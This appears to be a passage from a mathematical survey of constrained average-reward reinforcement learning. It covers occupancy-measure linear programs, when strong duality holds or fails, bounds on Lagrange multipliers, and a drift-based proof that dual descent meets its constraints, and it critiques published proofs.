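Textbook results guarantee a zero gap when the objective and the surpluses are concave functions of the decision variables, but long-run averages are not concave in the policy. Suppose the security robot goes to its charger with probability $\alpha$ in each step of patrolling and leaves it with probability $\beta$ in each step of charging, so that it charges a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ the share is 50 percent, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$ it is 10 percent. Averaging the two policies gives $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and a share of about 17 percent. If the share were concave in the policy, it would be at least 30 percent, the average of the two original shares.

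The difficulty disappears if we describe a policy by how it spends its time. Its occupancy measure $q(s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Every long-run average is then a weighted sum, $V_i = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$, which is linear in $q$. The constrained problem becomes the linear program

$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r_0(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

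$$\sum_{s,a} q(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} q(s',a')\, p(s \mid s',a') \;\text{ for every } s,$$

where $p(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. The last condition is flow balance: the agent must enter each state as often as it is there. To turn a solution back into a policy, choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q(s,a)/\sum_{a'} q(s,a')$. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces programs of this kind for average rewards to papers by Manne and De Ghellinck from 1960, and the study of added constraints to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman.

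The machine has only one state, so flow balance holds automatically. Let $x$ be the fraction of steps in which it works. The program is to maximise $x$ subject to $x \le 0.3$ and $0 \le x \le 1$. The Lagrangian is

$$x + \lambda(0.3 - x) = 0.3\lambda + (1-\lambda)x.$$

As before, the machine works ($x = 1$) when $\lambda < 1$ and idles ($x = 0$) when $\lambda > 1$, so

$$d(\lambda) = 0.3\lambda + \max(0,\, 1-\lambda).$$

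This is the machine's familiar dual function in another form, with its minimum of 0.3 at $\lambda = 1$. The solution of the linear program is also 0.3, so the gap is zero. (A multiplier of 1 still doesn't tell the machine how often to work, because every policy maximises the Lagrangian there.)

Each of the two straight pieces comes from one deterministic policy, either always working or always idling. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves more generally, for a problem that minimises average cost, that the dual function has finitely many linear pieces, each from a deterministic policy.

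A linear program with an optimal solution has no duality gap. It remains to check whether policies can produce every $q$ that satisfies the program's conditions. The program also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) handles uncertain ones with a method that does not rely on a zero duality gap.

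### A theorem about discounted returns

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the result that later papers most often cite. It shows that strong duality holds for bounded rewards under the Slater condition, which requires some policy to exceed every threshold. The theorem allows continuous states and actions, but it concerns discounted returns, with $\gamma < 1$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues restate it for long-run averages and cite this paper, although its proof doesn't cover averages.

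The proof uses the curve of best rewards, as in the energy-limit example. The best policies for two different sets of thresholds each have a discounted occupancy measure, which weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The set of all such measures is convex, so some policy has the measure halfway between these two, and its value for every reward is the average of theirs. This policy meets the halfway thresholds, so the best reward there is at least the average of the two original best rewards. The same argument works for any mixture, so the curve is concave and the gap is zero.

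In practice the agent chooses from a limited class of policies, such as those that a particular neural network can represent. Suppose that for every policy the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the restriction then costs little if $\varepsilon$ is small. With returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the scale of a reward per step, their argument gives

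$$P^\star \;\ge\; D^\star_\theta \;\ge\; P^\star - \Big(R_0 + R\sum_i \lambda^\varepsilon_i\Big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $D^\star_\theta$ is the minimum of the dual function for the limited class, $R_0$ bounds the size of the main reward, and $R$ bounds the size of the constraint rewards. The $\lambda^\varepsilon_i$ are the optimal multipliers when each threshold is raised slightly, by $R\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, making the constraints stricter.

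The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how small errors in a policy build up over time. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the discounted occupancy measures differ by at most 0.01 in total for $\gamma = 0.9$, by 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and by 1 for $\gamma = 0.999$. Two such measures always differ by at most 2, so the bound is trivial at $\gamma = 0.9995$. For long-run averages, no bound of this form can hold without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at the top of a staircase and nothing elsewhere, and can't climb back up. If it stays at the top, its long-run average is 1. If its network makes it step off with probability 0.001 per step, its long-run average is 0.

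Paternain and colleagues tested the effect on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the gap effectively vanished. It widened when they merged neighbouring cells, which forced the policy to act the same way in all of them, and with the coarsest grid the agent never learned a successful policy. They also caution that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. Such a network can't closely approximate every policy, so the theorem's $\varepsilon$ may not be small.

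### Processes with and without a way back

For long-run averages, the answer depends on where policies can get stuck. Three processes with two rooms, A and B, show the main cases:

| Structure | Small example | What can happen under a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | A → B → A → B: the robot must change rooms at every step and chooses only how much power to use | It keeps visiting both rooms |
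| Weakly communicating | A ⇄ B, with the option of staying in either room | It may stay for ever in the room where it starts, although it could cross |
| Multichain | A → B through a door that locks behind the robot, with the option of staying in A | It may stay in A, or move to B and never return |

In a unichain process, every deterministic policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps visiting forever, though it may visit other states finitely often. In a weakly communicating process, there is a group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and it eventually leaves all other states under every policy. Every unichain process is weakly communicating. "Multichain" is the general term for processes in which a policy may have several separate groups of states that the agent keeps visiting, possibly with no route between them.

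In the unichain case, every $q$ that satisfies the program's conditions is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. The constrained problem and the linear program are therefore equivalent, so strong duality holds whenever some policy can meet all the thresholds. Recent papers credit this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) adds that the long-run averages of the policy obtained from the solution don't depend on the starting state.

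Many ordinary tasks are not unichain. In the main example of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region between them. It can stay in either outer region indefinitely, so the policy of always staying has two separate groups of states. The unichain assumption is also hard to check. Kallenberg notes that deciding whether a process is unichain is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known, although it is easy to compute whether a process is communicating.

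### Strong duality for weakly communicating processes

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove strong duality for weakly communicating processes with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem requires only that some policy meets the threshold, and it also guarantees that some multiplier minimises the dual function. (They use it to analyse a learning algorithm with bounded violation.)

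The obstacle is that stationary policies can't produce every solution of the linear program. Yu, Baek and Lee adapt an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis's *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (2005). In the two rooms with the two-way door, the robot starts in A. It earns a constraint reward of 1 for each step it stays in A and a main reward of 1 for each step it stays in B. Crossing earns nothing, and the constraint threshold is 0.5.

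The linear program has the obvious solution of staying in A half the time, staying in B half the time and never crossing. No stationary policy can do that. A robot that crosses with fixed probabilities wastes some steps on crossing, and a robot that never crosses remains in A. If it leaves A with probability $\delta$ and B with probability $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, it meets the threshold exactly and its main reward is

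$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

This is about 0.39 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.49 for $\delta = 0.01$. It approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so the problem has no optimal stationary policy. The duality gap is still zero, because the dual function is the larger of $\lambda/2$ and $1 - \lambda/2$, and its minimum is also 0.5.

For the general proof, let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of all $q$ that are nonnegative, sum to 1 and satisfy flow balance. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{K}}$ be the set of occupancy measures that stationary policies produce from the given starting state. $\mathcal{K}$ is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, while $\widehat{\mathcal{K}}$ may be nonconvex. Yu, Baek and Lee show that the only points of $\mathcal{K}$ that can be missing from $\widehat{\mathcal{K}}$ are boundary points other than corners.

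The easiest inclusion is $\widehat{\mathcal{K}} \subseteq \mathcal{K}$. Every policy's long-run frequencies satisfy flow balance, so no policy can beat the linear program.

The next inclusion is $\operatorname{relint}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{K}}$, where the relative interior, $\operatorname{relint}(\mathcal{K})$, is $\mathcal{K}$ without its boundary. A point $q$ in the relative interior gives positive weight to every state-action pair that can have positive weight. The policy obtained from $q$ therefore takes every available route between the rooms with positive probability. It has only one group of recurring states, so its long-run frequencies equal $q$. Let $q^\star$ solve the linear program and let $\bar q$ be an interior point that exceeds the threshold. The mixtures $(1-\theta)q^\star + \theta \bar q$ are interior points that meet the threshold, and their reward approaches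 that of $q^\star$ as $\theta$ shrinks to zero. Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to the program's optimal reward.

The last inclusion is $\operatorname{ext}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{K}}$, where $\operatorname{ext}(\mathcal{K})$ is the set of corners. Each corner is the unique maximiser of some reward function. Without constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal for that reward. Interior points come arbitrarily close to the corner's value, so this policy must attain it, and its occupancy measure is therefore the corner. For fixed multipliers, the weighted reward is linear in $q$ and reaches its maximum over $\mathcal{K}$ at a corner, so the dual function has the same values whether we maximise over $\mathcal{K}$ or over policies. Including the corners also resolves the exceptional case in which no interior point exceeds the threshold.

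Together, the inclusions give

$$\sup_{\substack{q \in \widehat{\mathcal{K}} \\ V_1 \ge c_1}} V_0 \;=\; \max_{\substack{q \in \mathcal{K} \\ V_1 \ge c_1}} V_0 \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{q \in \mathcal{K}} \big[V_0 + \lambda(V_1 - c_1)\big] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda),$$

where the middle equality is the duality theorem for linear programs.

Yu, Baek and Lee state their theorem for one constraint, but the argument extends to several if the Slater condition holds. Mixing the occupancy measure of a policy that exceeds every threshold with a little of any interior point gives an interior point that also exceeds every threshold, and the rest of the proof still works. This covers the example with the three regions. With both multipliers at 1, the weighted reward in every region is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which is also the largest share of time the agent can spend in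 the middle. Infinite state and action spaces remain an open problem for this approach because the proof relies on finite-dimensional linear programs.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis had already shown that policies that use the past can reach all of $\mathcal{K}$, and that the realised frequencies converge with probability one. In the example with the two-way door, the robot can stay in each room a little longer on every visit, so it crosses less and less often. This result matters for dual descent because its multipliers also depend on the past.

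### One-way doors

Yu, Baek and Lee leave open whether strong duality holds for stationary policies in multichain processes, because the policy that links all the recurring states may not exist. The one-way door, which has the same structure as the irreversible move in Brázdil and colleagues' example, shows that strong duality can fail in this setting. The robot starts in A and earns a constraint reward of 1 per step in A and a main reward of 1 per step in B. The threshold is again 0.5.

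If a stationary policy leaves A with positive probability, the robot eventually crosses to B and stays there, averaging 1 for the main reward and 0 for the constraint reward. If the policy never leaves A, the averages are 0 and 1. Only staying in A meets the threshold, so $P^\star = 0$. The dual function is the larger of $\lambda/2$ and $1-\lambda/2$. Its minimum is $D^\star = 0.5$, so the gap is 0.5. The rewards are bounded, and the Slater condition holds because staying in A exceeds the threshold by 0.5. Since there is still a gap, the average-reward version of Paternain and colleagues' theorem also needs some condition on the structure of the process.

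The problem does not appear under discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that leaves A with probability about 0.0101 per step spends half of its discounted time in each room. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability needed for this even split shrinks to zero, and in the limit no probability achieves it.

Dual descent does badly here. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot crosses at once and can't come back. If it starts above 1, the robot stays in A and builds up a surplus, which lowers the multiplier until it falls below 1 and the robot crosses. Either way, the robot's constraint average tends to zero, even though staying in A would have met the threshold.

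Richer policies can close the gap, but only in expectation. Kallenberg reports that in multichain processes with constraints, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a solution that follows one stationary policy and switches once, at a random time, to another. For the robot at the one-way door, this amounts to the single coin flip in the example by Brázdil and colleagues, which meets the threshold in expectation but violates it in half of all runs.

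### How large the optimal multipliers can be

When strong duality does hold, the Slater condition limits the size of the optimal multipliers. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that exceeds every threshold by at least $C > 0$, and let $\lambda^\star$ minimise the dual function. Since $d(\lambda^\star)$ is the largest value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, it is at least the value for $\bar\pi$:

$$P^\star = d(\lambda^\star) \;\ge\; V_0(\bar\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda^\star_i\big(V_i(\bar\pi) - c_i\big) \;\ge\; V_0(\bar\pi) + C\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda^\star_i .$$

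Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda^\star_i \;\le\; \frac{P^\star - V_0(\bar\pi)}{C}.$$

For the machine, idling exceeds the threshold by 0.3 and earns nothing, so the bound is $0.3/0.3 = 1$, which equals the optimal multiplier. Yu, Baek and Lee derive the bound for one constraint. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most $1/C$, so their algorithm can cap the multiplier at $2/C$ without excluding the optimal value.

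When the margin is small, the multiplier can be large. Suppose that working uses $0.3 + C$ units of energy per step and idling uses $0.3 - C$, with the limit still at 0.3. The machine should work half the time, and the two weighted rewards are equal at $\lambda^\star = 1/(2C)$, which is 5 for $C = 0.1$ and 50 for $C = 0.01$. With $C = 0.01$ and a step size of 0.1, a multiplier that starts at zero rises by only 0.001 per step of work, so the machine works for about 50,000 steps before it first idles. By then it has used 500 units more than the limit allows.

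The multipliers don't have to grow as the margin shrinks. If we lower the original machine's limit from 0.3 towards zero, its optimal multiplier stays at 1. At a limit of exactly zero, where no policy has any margin, the dual function is $\max(0, 1-\lambda)$. Every multiplier from 1 upwards minimises it, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. No policy can meet a limit below zero. At $-0.1$, for example, the dual function is $-0.1\lambda + \max(0, 1-\lambda)$, which decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows, so the multiplier keeps growing.

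## Why are the thresholds met with probability one?

The accounting inequality implies that an average meets its threshold in the long run if $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to zero. The remaining step is to prove that this happens with probability one whenever the thresholds are attainable.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The central theorem in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concerns an agent that updates its multipliers after every epoch and always follows a policy $\pi(\lambda_k)$ that maximises the weighted reward. It makes three further assumptions:

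- Slater condition: some policy $\pi^\dagger$ exceeds every threshold by at least $C > 0$.
- Bounded rewards: $|r_i(s,a) - c_i| \le B$ for every state, action and constraint.
- Unbiased epochs: $\mathbb{E}[g_{i,k} \mid \lambda_k] = V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)) - c_i$, so an epoch's sampled surplus equals the policy's long-run surplus on average.

Let $\hat r_i(T)$ be the realised average of $r_i$ over the first $T$ steps of a run. Under these assumptions, with probability one, every constraint satisfies

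$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \hat r_i(T) \ge c_i,$$

and the main reward satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_0(T)\big] \ge P^\star - \frac{\eta B^2}{2}.$$

The constraints hold with probability one, while the bound on the main reward applies only to its expectation. The agent doesn't need to know $C$, $P^\star$ or the transition probabilities, because none of them appears in the update.

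The assumption of unbiased epochs excludes traps. In the one-way door example, a robot that leaves room A can't return. The rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds, but dual descent still fails. Once the robot is in room B, the multiplier rises above 1 and dual descent selects the policy of staying in A. That policy has a long-run surplus of 0.5 when measured from A, but the robot can't carry it out from B, so the sampled surplus is $-0.5$ in every epoch. The theorem doesn't apply because the epochs are biased.

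The proof also needs a bound on the main reward. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $r_0$, so that the long-run averages $V_0$ of any two policies differ by at most $R$.

### Large multipliers tend to shrink

The proof tracks the squared length of the multipliers, $\|\lambda\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. Replacing a negative number with zero can't increase its square, so the update gives

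$$\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2 \le \|\lambda_k - \eta g_k\|^2 = \|\lambda_k\|^2 - 2\eta\, \lambda_k \cdot g_k + \eta^2 \|g_k\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_k \cdot g_k = \sum_i \lambda_{i,k}\, g_{i,k}$. Each of the $m$ surpluses has size at most $B$, so the last term is at most $\eta^2 m B^2$. Whether the multipliers grow or shrink depends on the middle term, and so on the policy.

Because the epochs are unbiased, the expected value of $\lambda_k \cdot g_k$ is $\sum_i \lambda_{i,k}\big(V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)) - c_i\big)$. This is the Lagrangian of the maximising policy without its first term, so

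$$\lambda_k \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_k \mid \lambda_k] = d(\lambda_k) - V_0(\pi(\lambda_k)).$$

As in the bound on the optimal multipliers, comparing with the Slater policy $\pi^\dagger$ shows that $d(\lambda_k)$ is at least $V_0(\pi^\dagger) + C\|\lambda_k\|_1$, where $\|\lambda_k\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers. This gives

$$\lambda_k \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_k \mid \lambda_k] \;\ge\; C\|\lambda_k\|_1 + V_0(\pi^\dagger) - V_0(\pi(\lambda_k)) \;\ge\; C\|\lambda_k\|_1 - R.$$

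Putting this into the expansion of the square gives a bound on the drift, the expected change in squared length over one update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2 - \|\lambda_k\|^2 \mid \lambda_k\big] \;\le\; \eta^2 m B^2 + 2\eta R - 2\eta C \|\lambda_k\|_1.$$

The right-hand side is negative once $\|\lambda_k\|_1$ exceeds $(R + \eta m B^2/2)/C$. For the machine that works or idles, with $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 0.7$, $C = 0.3$ and $R = 1$, this level is about 3.4, but the multiplier starts to fall at 1. The bound is cautious because it allows for the current policy earning a full unit more than idling, although at high multipliers the current policy is idling.

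When the multipliers are large, the main reward has almost no effect on the choice of policy. A policy with poor surpluses on the heavily weighted constraints would then score lower than $\pi^\dagger$, so the agent never chooses it.

The multipliers don't all fall at once. For example, if the agent that must spend a third of its time in each of two outer regions has multipliers of 5 and 2 for those regions, it stays in the first region, where its surpluses are $2/3$ and $-1/3$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first multiplier falls to 4.93 and the second rises to 2.03. The squared length of the multiplier vector still falls, from 29 to about 28.5, because changes to the larger multiplier affect it more.

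### From the drift to a single run

The drift bound applies only to expectations, so it does not by itself prove the theorem, which is about individual runs. Neely solves the same problem for queues. Earlier analyses bounded the expected time average of a queue's length. For some systems with finitely or countably many states, standard results on Markov chains turn such bounds into statements about realised averages. But virtual queues, like multipliers, can take a continuum of values, which makes the conditions for the corresponding results hard to check.

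By Neely's Theorem 3, if the drift never exceeds some fixed constant and the changes in each queue have bounded second moments, then every queue's length divided by time tends to zero with probability one. This holds even if the drift is never negative.

A bounded drift requires only that some policy meets every threshold, with or without a margin. Repeating the calculation above with such a policy in place of $\pi^\dagger$ amounts to setting $C = 0$, and the drift is then at most

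$$A = \eta^2 m B^2 + 2\eta R.$$

So this half of the theorem holds without the Slater condition, provided that $R$ is finite.

Here is the argument for multipliers, where bounded steps make it simpler than in the general case. Adding up the drift over $K$ epochs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\lambda_K\|^2 \le \|\lambda_0\|^2 + AK,$$

so the multipliers typically grow no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. We need to exclude large values on individual runs. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to the squared length, this gives, for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

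$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|\lambda_K\| > \varepsilon K\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\lambda_K\|^2}{\varepsilon^2 K^2} \;\le\; \frac{\|\lambda_0\|^2 + A}{\varepsilon^2 K}.$$

For a noisy machine with the same constants as before and a multiplier that starts at zero, $A$ is about 0.205. After a million epochs, the multiplier has at most a 0.2 percent chance of exceeding $0.01K$, the level that would permit an average shortfall of 0.1.

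But a small probability at each $K$ isn't enough to guarantee that the thresholds are met with probability one. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ is infinite, so the bound doesn't rule out that every run has large multipliers infinitely often, at ever rarer times.

The remedy is to look first at only the epochs $K = 1, 4, 9, 16, \dots$. At $K = n^2$ the bound is proportional to $1/n^2$, so the probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of them occur. So on almost every run, $\|\lambda_{n^2}\| \le \varepsilon n^2$ from some $n$ onwards. This holds for each of $\varepsilon = \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$, so $\|\lambda_{n^2}\|/n^2$ tends to zero with probability one.

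We still need to cover the epochs between the squares. There are $2n+1$ updates from $n^2$ to $(n+1)^2$, and each raises a multiplier by at most $\eta B$, so a multiplier can climb by at most $(2n+1)\eta B$ between the squares. This is negligible compared with $n^2$, so $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to zero with probability one. The accounting inequality then implies that the thresholds are met with probability one. If $T$ falls in the middle of an epoch, the partial epoch adds at most $T_0 B$ to the accumulated shortfall, which tends to zero when divided by $T$.

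Neely's own proof allows the change at a single step to be any size. It uses times near $n^{1+\delta}$ for a small $\delta$, which are closer together than the squares. It also shows that, with probability one, the change at step $t$ is smaller than $t^{3/4}$ for all large enough $t$.

### What the Slater condition adds

Suppose an agent has only one policy, and in each step its constraint reward is $+1$ or $-1$, at random and independently of the past. The threshold is 0. With one-step epochs and $\eta = 1$, the multiplier rises by 1 after each $-1$ and falls by 1 after each $+1$, unless it is already zero. How it grows depends on the probability of $+1$:

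| Probability of $+1$ | Long-run surplus | Expected multiplier after a million steps | Expected multiplier after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $-0.2$ | about 200,000 | about 200 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 800 | about 25,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | about 2 | about 2 |

In the first row, no policy can meet the threshold, and the average shortfall stays at 0.2. In the second row, the threshold is attainable but with no margin. The multiplier keeps growing, but its ratio to the number of steps falls to about 0.0008 after a million steps and 0.000025 after a billion, so the average still meets the threshold in the long run. In the third row, the Slater condition holds with $C = 0.2$, and the expected multiplier stabilizes.

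For the general case, summing the full drift inequality over $K$ epochs shows that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\|\lambda_k\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{R + \eta m B^2/2}{C} + \frac{\|\lambda_0\|^2}{2\eta C K}.$$

Neely's Theorem 2 extends this to single runs. It requires that the drift become more negative as the queues grow and that the queues' changes have bounded fourth moments, which is always true when the steps are bounded. Under these conditions, the realised long-run average of the multipliers' sum is at most $(R + \eta m B^2/2)/C$ with probability one. The fraction of time that a multiplier spends above a level $q$ therefore shrinks to zero as $q$ grows.

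The Slater condition also limits how high the peaks can be. One step in Neely's analysis shows that outside some bounded region the length of the queue vector, and not only its square, falls by a fixed amount on average. For the multipliers that amount is $\eta C/2$ per update. A single update can't change the length by more than $\eta B\sqrt{m}$. Together, these two facts imply that for a small enough $\theta > 0$ there are constants $\rho < 1$ and $M$ such that

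$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{\theta\|\lambda_{k+1}\|} \;\le\; \rho\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{\theta\|\lambda_k\|} + M.$$

The left-hand side therefore stays below some constant $G$ for every $k$, and by Markov's inequality

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|\lambda_k\| > x\big) \le G e^{-\theta x}.$$

At $x = (2/\theta)\log k$ this probability is at most $G/k^2$, and the sum of these bounds over $k$ is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the multipliers eventually stay below $(2/\theta)\log k$ on almost every run, so the average shortfall after $K$ epochs is at most of order $(\log K)/K$. Without a margin, the argument gives only an expected shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

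Logarithmic growth does occur in the third row of the table, where the highest value the multiplier has reached so far is typically about 28 after a million steps and about 45 after a billion. Calvo-Fullana, Antón-Haro and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Routing and Scheduling Policies for Energy Harvesting Communication Networks*, require a stronger form of stability than is needed to meet long-run thresholds. Their condition is that, with probability one, no queue ever exceeds a fixed constant after some time. The example shows that a margin between service and arrivals isn't enough to guarantee this when arrivals are random, because the multiplier will eventually pass any level.

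### The proof through tightness

The 2021 proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead uses a property called tightness. A sequence of random multipliers is tight if, for every $\delta > 0$, there is one bounded region that contains each $\lambda_k$ with probability greater than $1 - \delta$. The proof has one argument that the multipliers are tight and another that tightness makes the realised averages meet their thresholds.

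The second argument works by contradiction. Suppose that on a share $\beta$ of all runs, the running average of some constraint reward keeps returning to a level below its threshold. The accounting inequality then implies that the multiplier grows arbitrarily large on each of these runs. The proof then concludes that, along some sequence of epochs, the multiplier lies outside any given bounded region with probability $\beta$, which would contradict tightness.

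This conclusion doesn't follow, because tightness restricts the multipliers at each epoch separately. The theorem is about whole runs, and the multipliers can peak at different times in different runs.

A badly behaved robot shows the difference. It must charge at least half of the time, its epochs last one step, and $\eta = 1$. Block $n$ runs from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$. In an ordinary block, the robot alternates between a step away from the charger and a step at the charger, so its multiplier alternates between 0.5 and 0. But with probability $1/n$, independently of the other blocks, it spends the first half of the block away and the second half charging, so the multiplier climbs to $2^n/4$ and then returns to zero. For example, block 20 begins at step 1,048,576, and there is a 5 percent chance that the multiplier climbs to 262,144 during the block.

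These multipliers are tight. At any step in block $n$, the multiplier exceeds 0.5 with probability at most $1/n$. For a given $\delta$, a region large enough to contain every possible peak in the first $1/\delta$ blocks therefore contains the multiplier with probability greater than $1-\delta$ at each step of every later block.

The robot still violates its constraint in the long run. The probabilities $1/n$ have an infinite sum and the blocks are independent, so the converse part of the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, infinitely many blocks contain a long absence. Halfway through such a block the step number is $1.5 \times 2^n$, so

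$$\frac{\lambda_k}{k} = \frac{2^n/4}{1.5 \times 2^n} = \frac{1}{6},$$

and the robot's share of charging has dropped from about a half to about a third. It keeps dropping to a third for ever, on almost every run.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot doesn't choose its actions by maximising a weighted reward. It does show that tightness doesn't guarantee that the thresholds are met. Tightness isn't necessary either. In the second row of the earlier table, the multiplier spreads out over larger and larger values and isn't tight, but its ratio to $K$ tends to zero and the threshold is met.

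The first argument in the 2021 proof is incomplete too. It starts with multipliers outside a bounded set and shows that their expected squared distance from the optimal multipliers doesn't grow before they first enter the set. It doesn't cover what happens after they leave the set again, which they may do many times. The exponential bound $G e^{-\theta x}$ holds at every epoch, so the multipliers are tight under the Slater condition.

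The same part of the text prints a convexity inequality the wrong way round. By the definition of a subgradient,

$$(\lambda - \lambda^\star)\cdot \mathbb{E}[g \mid \lambda] \;\ge\; d(\lambda) - d(\lambda^\star),$$

where the 2021 text has $\le$. The next line of the proof is what the correct inequality gives, so this is only a misprint.

These criticisms concern the February 2021 version, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues revised in 2023. The claim about the thresholds doesn't depend on the tightness argument. The drift argument proves it without the Slater condition if the main reward is bounded and some policy meets every threshold.

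### How much reward the agent gives up

The bound on the main reward comes from the same expansion of the squared length. Take expectations and add up the inequality over epochs $0$ to $K-1$. Since $\|\lambda_K\|^2$ can't be negative,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k \cdot g_k] \;\le\; \frac{\|\lambda_0\|^2}{2\eta K} + \frac{\eta m B^2}{2}.$$

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call the limiting form of this inequality ergodic complementary slackness. In ordinary optimisation, complementary slackness means that each multiplier times its constraint's surplus is zero at the optimum, so a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint has no surplus. Here, the expected sum of these products is at most a small positive number in the long run.

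The reward of the policy in epoch $k$ is the dual function minus the price-weighted surpluses:

$$V_0(\pi(\lambda_k)) = d(\lambda_k) - \lambda_k\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_k \mid \lambda_k] \;\ge\; P^\star - \lambda_k\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_k \mid \lambda_k].$$

Suppose that the epoch averages of $r_0$ are unbiased as well. Averaging over the epochs then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KT_0}\sum_{t=0}^{KT_0-1} r_0(s_t,a_t)\right] \;\ge\; P^\star - \frac{\eta m B^2}{2} - \frac{\|\lambda_0\|^2}{2\eta K}.$$

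The last term accounts for the reward lost by starting with a high multiplier. For the machine with $\lambda_0 = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it allows a total loss of 20 units, and the actual loss is about ten.

This lower bound requires only weak duality, $d(\lambda) \ge P^\star$. Strong duality gives the upper bound. For the optimal multipliers $\lambda^\star$, the expected weighted reward in any epoch is $\mathcal{L}(\pi(\lambda_k), \lambda^\star)$, which is at most $d(\lambda^\star) = P^\star$. No long-run average surplus is negative, so the main reward alone can't average more than $P^\star$ either. Its long-run expected average therefore lies between $P^\star - \eta m B^2/2$ and $P^\star$.

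The theorem as printed has $\eta B^2/2$, without the factor $m$, because the proof uses $B^2$ as a bound on $\|g_k\|^2$. This is correct for a single constraint, but with $m$ constraints that each have a surplus of size up to $B$, $\|g_k\|^2$ can reach $mB^2$. The bound fails for the agent with the two outer regions, where $B^2$ is $4/9$ but an epoch spent entirely in one outer region has $\|g_k\|^2 = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9$. Ribeiro's version for wireless networks avoids the problem by bounding the expected squared length of the whole vector.

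The missing factor $m$ can change the result. Suppose the machine has 100 copies of its energy limit, each with its own multiplier, and $\eta = 0.1$. Only the sum of the multipliers affects the machine's choices, and one step of work raises this sum by $100 \times 0.07 = 7$. The machine therefore behaves exactly like the one with a single limit and $\eta = 10$, which works one step in four. It earns 0.25 per step, 0.05 less than the best possible. This loss is larger than the 0.0245 allowed by the printed bound, but within the 2.45 allowed by the bound with the factor $m$. The example is artificial, but tasks with many closely related constraints can have a similar problem, which a smaller step size fixes.

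The guarantee for the main reward need not stay an expectation. The dual function is at least $P^\star$ and also at least $V_0(\pi^\dagger) + C\|\lambda\|_1$, so it is at least any mixture of the two:

$$d(\lambda) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)P^\star + \alpha V_0(\pi^\dagger) + \alpha C\|\lambda\|_1, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

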